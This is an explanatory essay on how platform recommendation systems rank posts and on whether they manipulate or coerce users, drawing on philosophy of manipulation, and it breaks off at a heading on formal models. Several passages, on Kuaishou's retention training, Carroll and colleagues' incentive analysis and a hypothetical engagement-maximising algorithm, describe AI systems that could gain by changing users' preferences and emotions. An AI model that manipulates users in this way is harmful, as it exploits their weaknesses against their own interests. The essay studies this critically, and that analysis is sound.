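# Do AI recommendation systems manipulate what people believe and want, and how would that differ from coercion?

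## How recommendation systems choose what people see

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular user. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all use one. These systems are useful because nobody can look through everything on a large platform, but they also give a few companies a good deal of influence over what billions of people see. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) notes that critics have blamed Facebook's algorithms for radicalising users, TikTok's for flooding teenagers with eating-disorder videos and Twitter's for political bias.

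Complaints like these often assume that the selection of items changes what people believe or want. That is an empirical question, but whether such a change counts as manipulation depends partly on what the word means, and philosophers disagree about that. They commonly distinguish manipulation from coercion, which threatens to make a person's alternatives worse, and from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to assess.

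Engagement means users' measured clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In an algorithmic feed, a recommendation system chooses and orders the posts. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Platforms choose which feed people see first. X, formerly Twitter, opens on an algorithmic feed called "For You", and users must switch manually to a feed of accounts they follow, according to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a 2026 note from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI.

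### The four stages of a feed

Companies keep most of their code and data private, but their engineers publish papers, and leaks and journalism provide some of the missing details. Thorburn and colleagues use these sources to reconstruct a pipeline of four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

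The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as nudity or copyright infringement. Some doubtful items stay in the pool with a flag that lowers their score later. Moderation typically removes the same items for everyone, whereas the results of later stages depend on the user.

Candidate generation then narrows the pool, which can contain billions of items, to about 500 that might interest one user. Because there are so many items, this step has to be rather crude and use little computation on each. On a feed built around following, most candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, though X mixes in posts from other accounts. In the code that X (2026) published, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search finds the posts whose numbers most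 closely match the user's.

Ranking gives each candidate a score. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's current ranker. The ranker takes as input up to 1,000 posts that a member has recently been shown and what the member did about each one. It then predicts how likely the member is to linger on a new post, like it, comment on it or share it, and a formula combines these predictions into one score. The whole process has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

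The ranker scores each post separately, so the top of the list may be ten versions of the same story. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole. X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, and YouTube has tested a limit on how many similar videos can appear close together. The user sees the top of the adjusted list, often with advertisements that a different system picked.

### The scoring formula

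Most of the argument about recommendation systems concerns the ranking stage. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity, quotes the simplified formula that Thorburn and colleagues use to illustrate it:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for probability. The first four terms are predictions of what this user will do with this post. The last three are estimates of what sort of post it is, and they lower the score. People say that platforms "optimise for engagement" because of formulas like this, though Thorburn and colleagues point out that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

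Suppose a city changes its bus routes. One post gives the new timetable, and another accuses the council of despising its passengers. The predictions in the table are invented, and measuring viewing time in minutes is an assumption.

| Term | Weight | Timetable post: prediction | Points | Angry post: prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
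| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Viewing time (minutes) | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| **Total** | | | **1.20** | | **1.67** |

The angry post ranks first, even though this user is a little more likely to "like" the timetable. Its lead comes mainly from comments and shares, not from any reward for anger itself. If the clickbait estimate for the angry post rose from 3% to 8%, its score would drop to 1.17, just below the timetable's. The timetable would also rank first, by 1.10 to 0.95, if engineers cut the weight on comments to 1 and on shares to 2. The company chooses these weights, and its choice affects which post the user sees first.

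Major platforms kept their real weights secret until 2023, when Twitter became the first to publish its engagement formula, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X published working weights again on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for a Russian technology site that copying a link then counted 40 times as much as a like. The weights change over time. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's running analysis of the public code, put the weight on a predicted "not interested" response at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by December, compared with 0.708 for a like. X multiplies these weights by predicted probabilities, so it does not subtract 55.72 from a post's score each time somebody taps the button.

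A post's score is also a poor guide to how many people it will reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against assuming that this meant two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to those responses. The actual increase in reach could have been smaller or larger.

### The next click and the next month

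The formula above applies to one post at one moment. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls such systems "myopic" because they estimate the user's immediate response and ignore how the recommendation affects later behaviour. The Google researchers tested an alternative, reinforcement learning, in which software takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time.

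A choice between two videos shows the difference, again with invented numbers. A user would click the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.20, and would watch either for two minutes. A myopic system shows the first, because it has the higher expected watch time, 0.6 minutes against 0.4. But suppose that people who watch the first video spend another 10 minutes on the platform over the following weeks, and people who watch the second spend another 25. The expected total is then 0.30 × 12 = 3.6 minutes for the first and 0.20 × 27 = 5.4 for the second, so a system that maximises engagement over weeks shows the second.

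Measuring a recommendation's long-term effect directly would take weeks, so the software estimates it. It adds the engagement observed with the clicked video to its current estimate of the user's engagement from the next visit onward, giving less weight to more distant visits. As training repeats this over many users' histories, the estimates for earlier recommendations come to reflect what happened on later visits. Ie and colleagues tested the method on a small share of YouTube's traffic for three weeks. Users in the trial had more engagement time per session than users of the existing system, which Google had already tuned heavily for immediate engagement.

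Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used reinforcement learning to set the weights. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that picks eight weights at every request, one for each predicted response, such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The training rewards a short gap before the user reopens the app, along with watch time and interactions in the meantime. Compared with a standard method of searching for good weights, this raised the frequency of app openings by 0.45% and daily users by 0.2% after about 100 days, and Kuaishou then launched it fully. The app still ranks videos by a weighted sum, but the weights are now chosen to bring the user back. Since people's tastes affect whether they come back, a system with this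 aim could in principle gain by changing those tastes.

In practice the two approaches have partly merged. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), an account of work at Pinterest, describes a general move from short-term signals towards retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Reinforcement learning is still awkward to run, it explains, because it needs a lot of interaction data, must choose among a huge number of items, and relies on rewards that may suit one part of an app but not another. Pinterest instead looked for early behaviour that tends to precede a return, such as saving an image or exploring related ones, and added predictions of that behaviour to an ordinary weighted sum. An image that someone opens and abandons within about a second counts against similar recommendations. Pinterest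 also gives extra weight in training to images that people engage with outside their established interests, on the theory that new interests help to retain users. The gains were small, around 0.1% in weekly users for one of these signals.

### Language models in the pipeline

Some recommendation systems now use language models, the technology behind chatbots. YouTube uses one to generate candidates. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, gave every video a short code based on its content and on which videos people tend to watch together. They further trained an existing language model on watch histories and on text about the videos, such as titles and transcripts. Then they taught it to write the codes of videos a user is likely to click, much as a chatbot writes the next words of a sentence. More than 95% of the codes it wrote matched real videos.

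X's ranking model is based on the design of the company's Grok language model and predicts 15 kinds of response, from likes to blocks. X states that it has removed every hand-written feature for judging relevance and relies on this model instead. Leibniz-HBI noted in January 2026 that the training data and the final model were not public, which left Grok's exact role unclear.

LinkedIn made more limited use of language models, with a small one condensing each member's profile into numbers for its ranking model. This helps most with members who have fewer than ten past actions on record. Hertel and colleagues also tried having language models do all the ranking, but a purpose-built model gave them a better balance between results and computing power used.

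### What is shown, done, believed and wanted

Public argument about feeds often confuses exposure, behaviour, belief and preference. Exposure is what the system shows, and behaviour is what people do in response. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a preference is what a person wants or ranks higher. In the bus example, the angry post at the top of the feed is exposure and a furious comment under it is behaviour. The commenter may or may not come to believe that the council despises passengers. Someone who comments on such posts every evening may still want fewer of them. That wish can be a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one were less drawn to quarrels. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that was caused by something the system showed.

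Behaviour is by far the easiest of these for a platform to record, but it is a poor guide to the rest. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform would record the same twelve seconds whether the user enjoyed the video and wants more, or it caught their eye but they have no preference either way or consider such videos a waste of time. It would also record twelve seconds if the user hated the video and watched anyway, or had looked up because a spouse was talking.

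Good studies therefore measure exposure, behavior, attitudes and knowledge separately. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election, recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. It used surveys to measure attitudes and knowledge of the news, because click logs don't record them.

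### How to read the experiments

Stray and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned participants to an altered feed or to a control group with the platform's usual ranking. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them suggests that the feed caused it. Platforms call their own randomised experiments A/B tests. Without random assignment, causes are hard to identify. Pinterest's engineers found that people with longer sessions came back sooner, but this may be only because keen users do both, and the engineers described the finding as observational.

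Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, then subtract one rating from the other. Stray and colleagues found that their altered feeds narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees on average. On a broader index, which added questions about social distance, the reduction was 0.03 standard deviations.

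A standard deviation (s.d.) is the typical spread of a measure across people, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. Men's heights within a country have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.03 s.d. on height would be about 2 millimetres. The result was statistically significant (p < 0.05). If the feeds had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter, and a small average effect can include larger changes in some people and none in others.

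## How manipulation differs from coercion and from persuasion

Whether a feed manipulates people depends on how it changes their beliefs. An experiment showing that a feed changed beliefs is not enough to establish manipulation, because a good newspaper article changes beliefs too. Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion and coercion.

Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) illustrates coercion and persuasion with the example of Valerie, who has some money. Cody demands her money or her life, which is attempted coercion. Rick, a charity worker, tries rational persuasion by pointing out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both men want her to hand over money, but neither is manipulating her. A man who played on her guilt about her new coat until she paid would probably be manipulating her.

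### Coercion, threats and baselines

Most recent work on coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's definition, in which P coerces Q if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action A;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- the claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
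- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q holds back from doing A;
- Q holds back at least partly to make that consequence less likely.

In a robbery, the robber (P) threatens to shoot the victim (Q) for keeping the wallet (A). Nozick's definition excludes many things that people loosely call coercion. P must communicate something, so silently rearranging Q's surroundings does not count. Q must also give in, so a threat that Q ignores is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers accept this second requirement, but some regard coercion as a technique that a person can use without success. Some also object that the definition leaves out physical force, such as locking a person up.

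The definition does not yet separate threats from offers, because both attach a consequence to what a person does. A robber proposes to harm Valerie unless she hands over her wallet, while a travel agent proposes to give her a holiday if she pays. Philosophers distinguish the two by comparing the outcome she likes less with a baseline, meaning her situation without the proposal. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat because he would leave Valerie worse off than the baseline if she refused. The travel agent is making an offer because refusing would leave her no worse off, since people normally don't get holidays without paying for them.

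The difficulty is that "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can only gain, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. Michael Gorr, another philosopher, wanted the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case. But people would like free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company would seem to coerce customers whenever it cut them off for not paying.

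Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* has become the standard starting point. It holds that a proposal is coercive when it meets two conditions. The first sets a moral baseline: the proposal must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. The second is that the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating might meet the second condition if the demand is to sign a contract, but not if it is to commit murder.

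*Coercion*, Kiener's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives arguments for and against moral tests of this kind. These tests explain why a boss who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex is coercing her, while a boss who threatens to fire her for not doing her job is not. They work less well when a police officer tells a gunman to drop the gun or be shot, because the threat is legitimate yet looks coercive. Philosophers who prefer a morally neutral definition can accept that the officer is coercing the gunman. They can look instead at how harmful the alternatives seem to the person, or at how much power one side has over the other. But they often admit that such a definition does not directly settle when coercion cancels consent or excuses wrongdoing, which is usually why we ask whether someone was coerced.

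A few philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who is offered work at starvation wages. If the employer also stops anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman compares the offer with the life the worker could have reached by leaving, and by that standard it is coercive. The Stanford entry suggests that this may be largely a dispute about words, since the ban on boats does the coercing. The example is still useful for thinking about platforms, because a company can make a service hard to leave and then offer terms that look good only to people who cannot go elsewhere.

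### Changing the options or changing the decision

According to the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A robber, for example, does not need to confuse his victim, who hands over the money because she is thinking clearly.

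Ranking is hard to classify as either coercion or manipulation because it affects both what a user can realistically choose and what the user thinks about. A post in four-thousandth place is still available, but hardly anyone will scroll that far. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a search engine could exert "coercive power" by hiding results from a user who depends on it, drawing on a definition of coercion as narrowing a person's acceptable choices to one. The search engine coerces nobody by Nozick's definition, since it makes no threat. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes a summary of the field in which restricting the information a person receives is the most discussed form of manipulation. Manipulation seems the better label here, because hiding results affects the user only by keeping the user unaware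 of them.

Noggle also describes a case that does not fit Raz's contrast. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and the police bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. Smith has tricked the police, but the officer believes none of it and admits him only because there is now no real alternative. Most people would say that Smith manipulated the officer too, although he changed the officer's situation rather than the officer's reasoning. Noggle calls this situational manipulation and the trick on the police psychological manipulation. Some writers count only the psychological kind as manipulation, while others count both. The choice affects whether a platform manipulates users when it keeps them by making it inconvenient to leave.

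Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is much too broad. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that people smile at clerks and dress up for job interviews to influence others without giving them reasons, and hardly anybody calls this manipulation. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, but the pictures are not obviously manipulative either.

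Todd suggests two reasons why it seems innocent for a man to wear cologne on a date. He is not using any special knowledge of his date's psychology, and people who agree to a date know that such tactics are part of it. Todd thinks the first reason may also explain why much advertising does not amount to manipulation, since marketers typically rely on general facts about people. That defence is weaker for a recommendation system such as LinkedIn's, whose ranker uses each member's own recent behaviour. However, special knowledge does not guarantee success. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that the loudest claims for psychological profiling come from the firms that sell it, and that researchers have questioned how well it works.

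### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Influence is covert, in their sense, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The definition works best where people do not notice what is influencing them. A surgeon, for instance, can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. There is some evidence that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate, and a patient swayed by the wording would probably never know that it had made a difference.

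Defining manipulation as hidden influence also clearly separates it from coercion, because a robber has to make the threat known. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, considers this the definition's main theoretical attraction. If an influence is open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it when the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion when the target goes along unwillingly. Requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids this dilemma.

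Klenk nevertheless rejects the definition, because some manipulation is obvious. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his adult daughter to visit New York. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She can see exactly what he is doing. In Moti Gorin's example, a man competes for a promotion with a colleague recovering from alcoholism. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of his aim, until she relapses.

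Carroll and colleagues defend covertness as a likely requirement. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Oddly, this would count the father as coercing his daughter, though he threatens her with nothing beyond her parents' worry. Jongepier and Klenk mention a better reply while discussing Netflix's autoplay and Facebook's feed. Most users know in a general way that these features exist to keep them watching, but they may lose sight of it while they are absorbed. Hidden influence could then include influence that a person knows about in theory but overlooks at the time.

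**Interference with responding to reasons.** Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. The person still uses their own judgement, and the manipulator may depend on it. The colleague with the drinks fits this account well. The recovering alcoholic has strong reasons to stay sober, and her colleague tries, quite openly, to make her fail to act on them.

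Gorin defends a related view, that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In one of his cases, a politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. The case is hard for Renzo to classify as manipulation because the voters have reasoned well. Gorin can still count it as manipulation, because the politician would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better.

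Pressure is a problem for both views. If a friend will sulk for a week unless you come to a party, the sulking gives you a real reason to go, and going is a sensible response. Yet this kind of emotional blackmail is a standard example of manipulation. It is also unclear which reasons count. Someone who opens a video app at eleven at night has reasons both to relax and to sleep, and whether the app interferes with their ability to respond to reasons may depend on which one a philosopher puts first.

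On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically or probably against the person's interests. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and makes him unjustifiably jealous.

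Supporters disagree about whose standards matter. Someone who sincerely spreads a false alarm is not manipulating anyone if the relevant standards are the influencer's own, but might be if they are objective. This disagreement matters more for software, since a ranking model presumably has no standards of its own about which emotions are suitable.

The usual counterexample is nagging, since a child who asks for ice cream forty times deceives nobody. Noggle's more recent work tries to include such cases by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this view, pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. The Stanford entry on manipulation describes the claim about pressure as still unproven. If it is right, it would apply to someone who means to stop watching at eleven and is still watching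 at one, without ever having believed anything false.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, placed some kinds of pressure between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient does not think taking the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Others say pressure becomes coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it.

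This account easily explains why nagging, sulking and the father's guilt trip are manipulative. It doesn't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, since he puts no pressure on him. Most of its supporters accept this and claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

In one of the earliest papers on the subject, Joel Rudinow said that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That covers the examples but does not explain what they have in common. Cohen suspects that no definition will work and argues that people call an influence manipulative when it sufficiently resembles operating somebody like a machine. Relevant features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target does not want, but no single set of them is essential. Barnhill suggests finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is objectionable.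 For a platform, this is usually more useful than arguing about whether the word "manipulation" applies.

### Can software manipulate anyone?

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. The philosopher Marcia Baron observes that it would be strange to apologise for having manipulated someone without realising it. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that might lie behind this. A manipulator must be able to form intentions at all, and must have a particular intention, such as leading the target astray. A ranking model arguably meets neither requirement.

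Even people, though, can manipulate others without fully intending to. Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and in a way that is the purpose of the presents, although she doesn't consciously plan it.

The Stanford entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and screen layouts, and keeps whatever holds users longest. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. One could say that manipulation requires intent, or drop that requirement, but according to the entry, many people will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers take a middle position, in which software manipulates only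 in a looser sense or has "manipulation-like" effects.

#### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists, propose four properties to examine rather than offering a definition, and explain why each property is hard to measure.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for one by diagramming the causes and effects that lead from the system's choices to its reward. If a path passes through the user's preferences or moods, changing them could increase the reward. The system may still fail to change them, because it has too little data or has learned another strategy. Systems trained to maximize engagement over weeks have more opportunity to influence people than systems trained to maximize the next click, because addiction takes more than one step to develop.

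Carroll and colleagues use *intent* in a sense that requires no consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents. A system that tries items at random will sometimes show a user something harmful, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. One proposed test for intent, modelled on criminal law, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Another is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If it finds new ways to keep its influence over people, that looks like planning. Foresight is especially hard to establish, since many systems contain no model of the world that an engineer could inspect.

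*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking users may not measure it reliably, because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and users may be wrong about how the system works, which even its engineers may not know.

*Harm* means that people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence, so it needs a baseline, just as coercion does. Comparing users with how they were at the start would treat every change as suspect, including learning something from the news. Comparing them with users who had no recommendation system requires deciding what those users would have instead, which could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no app at all. Each baseline gives a different answer, and choosing between them involves a judgement about which changes in people are good.

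Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting every intentional influence on users as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

#### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk designed his own account partly with software in mind. He first called manipulation "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he changed the word to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. On this account, manipulation is influence directed at some goal, by means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. The father in Barnhill's example fits this definition because he uses whatever will keep his daughter at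 home. The politician with sound arguments fits it too, since she chose them only to win votes.

Klenk also replaces intention with function. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no designer intended this. He applies the same reasoning to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which he describes as optimising for a goal regardless of whether a video gives the user any reason to watch it. Jongepier and Klenk explain that coercion remains separate because a robber needs the victim to understand that there is a very good reason to pay.

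The account may count too much as manipulation. A music app that plays a song because the listener will probably enjoy it reveals no reasons either, and few people would complain. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that the account might apply only where the influencer has a duty of care, or that some indifferent influence is manipulative but benign. Klenk also tentatively suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would have chosen to reveal reasons. A company could compare its engagement ranking with a ranking built to show users what they have good reason to see. If the two were nearly identical, the charge of indifference would be much weaker.

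#### The company as the manipulator

Another answer is that the company is the manipulator and the software is only its tool. This avoids puzzles about machine minds, because people at the company choose what the system maximises. At Kuaishou, for example, engineers decided to reward the software for bringing users back sooner.

Klenk sees only a weak connection between what anyone at Facebook intended and what the feed did to a particular user, even though Sean Parker, the company's former president, has said that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". The engineers may never have foreseen the tactic the system learned.

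The Stanford entry on manipulation suggests relaxing the intent requirement, so that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from treating users manipulatively. This resembles Baron's recklessness and seems the most workable way to hold anyone to account. It also allows for degrees of fault. A company that never checks how its ranker holds people's attention is careless, but if it learns from an A/B test that the ranker does so by frightening them, and keeps the design because the numbers are good, it intends the result in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues also stress that talking about a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

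### One user and five designs

Suppose that Lena has an account on an app that combines a social feed with a shop. She meets five designs.

1. The app suggests a video about bread, with a true note that it chose the video because she watched two others on sourdough. She can turn such suggestions off.
2. The app orders her feed by predicted clicks, comments and viewing time, and does not explain this.
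3. A label beside a mixing bowl tells her that only two are left. The warehouse has 4,000.
4. Lena is tired of the feed and would like to leave, but her friends arrange everything there.
5. The app announces that it will close her account, which holds ten years of photographs, unless she lets it track her location.

The verdicts below come from applying each definition to these invented designs.

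| Design | Coercion | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained suggestion | No | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Unexplained engagement ranking | No | Partly | Depends on what it shows and why | Depends on what it shows | No | Yes |
| False scarcity notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Feed that is hard to leave | No, unless the company blocks the exit | No | No | No | Yes, if the company applies it | Yes, if the design is meant to keep her |
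| Threat to close the account | Depends on her rights and alternatives | No | No | No | Yes, if it falls short of coercion | No |

The false notice is the easiest case to classify as manipulation, since every account of manipulation fits it to some extent. It gives Lena a false belief, depends on her not finding out that the notice is false, and hurries her. It is not coercion, because the company does not threaten her.

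The explained suggestion is close to rational persuasion. But if the company added the note only because notes increase clicks, the company resembles Gorin's politician, who gave good reasons only because they worked. On Klenk's account, the suggestion would then be manipulative. Most people would probably be more lenient, because the note is true and Lena can act on it.

The accounts differ most on engagement ranking, the design that most users meet. Lena may know that the app wants her attention without knowing why a particular post is at the top, so the influence is partly hidden. Whether it tricks her depends on the posts. A feed of friends' holiday pictures need not give her any false belief or unsuitable emotion, but one that keeps showing her rare crimes may leave her more afraid than the facts justify, and Noggle's standard for attention would also apply. On Renzo's account, somebody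 must also have intended her to fall short. Only Klenk's account plainly classifies engagement ranking as manipulative, and it does so for both feeds. A general claim that engagement ranking is manipulative depends heavily on Klenk's definition or one like it. On the trickery account, researchers would first have to find out what the ranking shows people and how that affects their beliefs.

Lena is thinking clearly when she stays on the feed that is hard to leave. Her friends are a good reason to stay, and nobody has threatened her. If the company merely benefits from those friendships, it is hard to call this manipulation. If it deliberately prevents her from messaging her friends from other apps, it is closer to Smith on the water tower, who made sure the clinic had no good alternative. It also resembles the employer who bans boats, and Zimmerman would judge the company's terms by comparing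 them with the life online Lena could have had if she had been free to go. Surveys and experiments would be needed to measure how strongly such ties keep people on real platforms.

Whether the company is threatening Lena when it says it will close her account depends on the baseline. Accounts usually stay open, so by the statistical baseline this is a threat. Wertheimer would ask whether she is entitled to keep the account without being tracked. If she has paid for a year's storage, she probably is. If the service is free and she agreed that the company could end it at any time, the company can argue that it is only changing the terms of an offer. Under Wertheimer's test, coercion also requires that she cannot reasonably refuse. She can if the app lets her download her photographs, but she may not be able to if her customers can reach her only through the app. Under Nozick's definition, it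 is coercion only if she also gives in, so if she refuses and loses the account, the company has only attempted coercion.

Suppose instead that the app has been tracking Lena for years without permission and now proposes to stop if she pays a monthly fee. This resembles the case of the slave owner, with far lower stakes. The proposal is a generous offer compared with what usually happens, but if she has a right not to be tracked, it is a threat to keep violating that right unless she pays.

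### Consent, responsibility and remedy

The distinction matters most directly for consent. If Lena agrees to tracking because of a wrongful threat that she cannot reasonably resist, her agreement is not valid. But a threat can be wrongful without being serious enough to invalidate consent. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's windows unless they consent to something. The victim could refuse and demand compensation afterwards. A threat to close an account Lena rarely opens may be similar. For this reason, some philosophers think there are several concepts of coercion: one for wrongful interference, one for invalid consent and one for reduced blame.

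Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent as well, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation undermines autonomy, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices. One reply is that false information makes people less able to achieve what they have chosen to pursue. Lena chose to buy the bowl, but she might have waited for a sale if she had known about the other 3,998. People can also consent to influence in advance. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics.

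We normally blame people less for what they do under coercion, but manipulated people seem to keep more control. Someone who posts abuse under an infuriating video is still responsible for it, even if the company that promoted the video shares the blame. Companies may reply that they cannot be at fault for choosing an order for a feed, since it has to have one. Defenders of "nudges", design choices that steer people without removing options, argue similarly that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford entry on manipulation gives the counterexample of a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not permit a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

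Proving manipulation would not settle whether the company did wrong, since few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be fully justified. Proving manipulation is not always necessary either. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. On that view, a complaint about the scarcity notice could rest on the lie alone. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, favours a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition would be enough to identify the practices governments should regulate. Existing laws have their own definitions.

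The remedy depends on what is wrong with the design. A company can withdraw a threat, or make it harmless by letting users take their photographs with them. It can correct a false notice. Explaining the ranking would help with hidden influence, but it wouldn't help someone who stays because of friends and needs a way to reach them from elsewhere. Nor would an explanation satisfy Klenk, because even if a company fully discloses that it ranks posts by engagement, the ranking may still take no account of whether users have any reason to see them. To meet that objection, the company would have to change what the system ranks for.

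## Formal models and simulations: why a system might gain by changing its users

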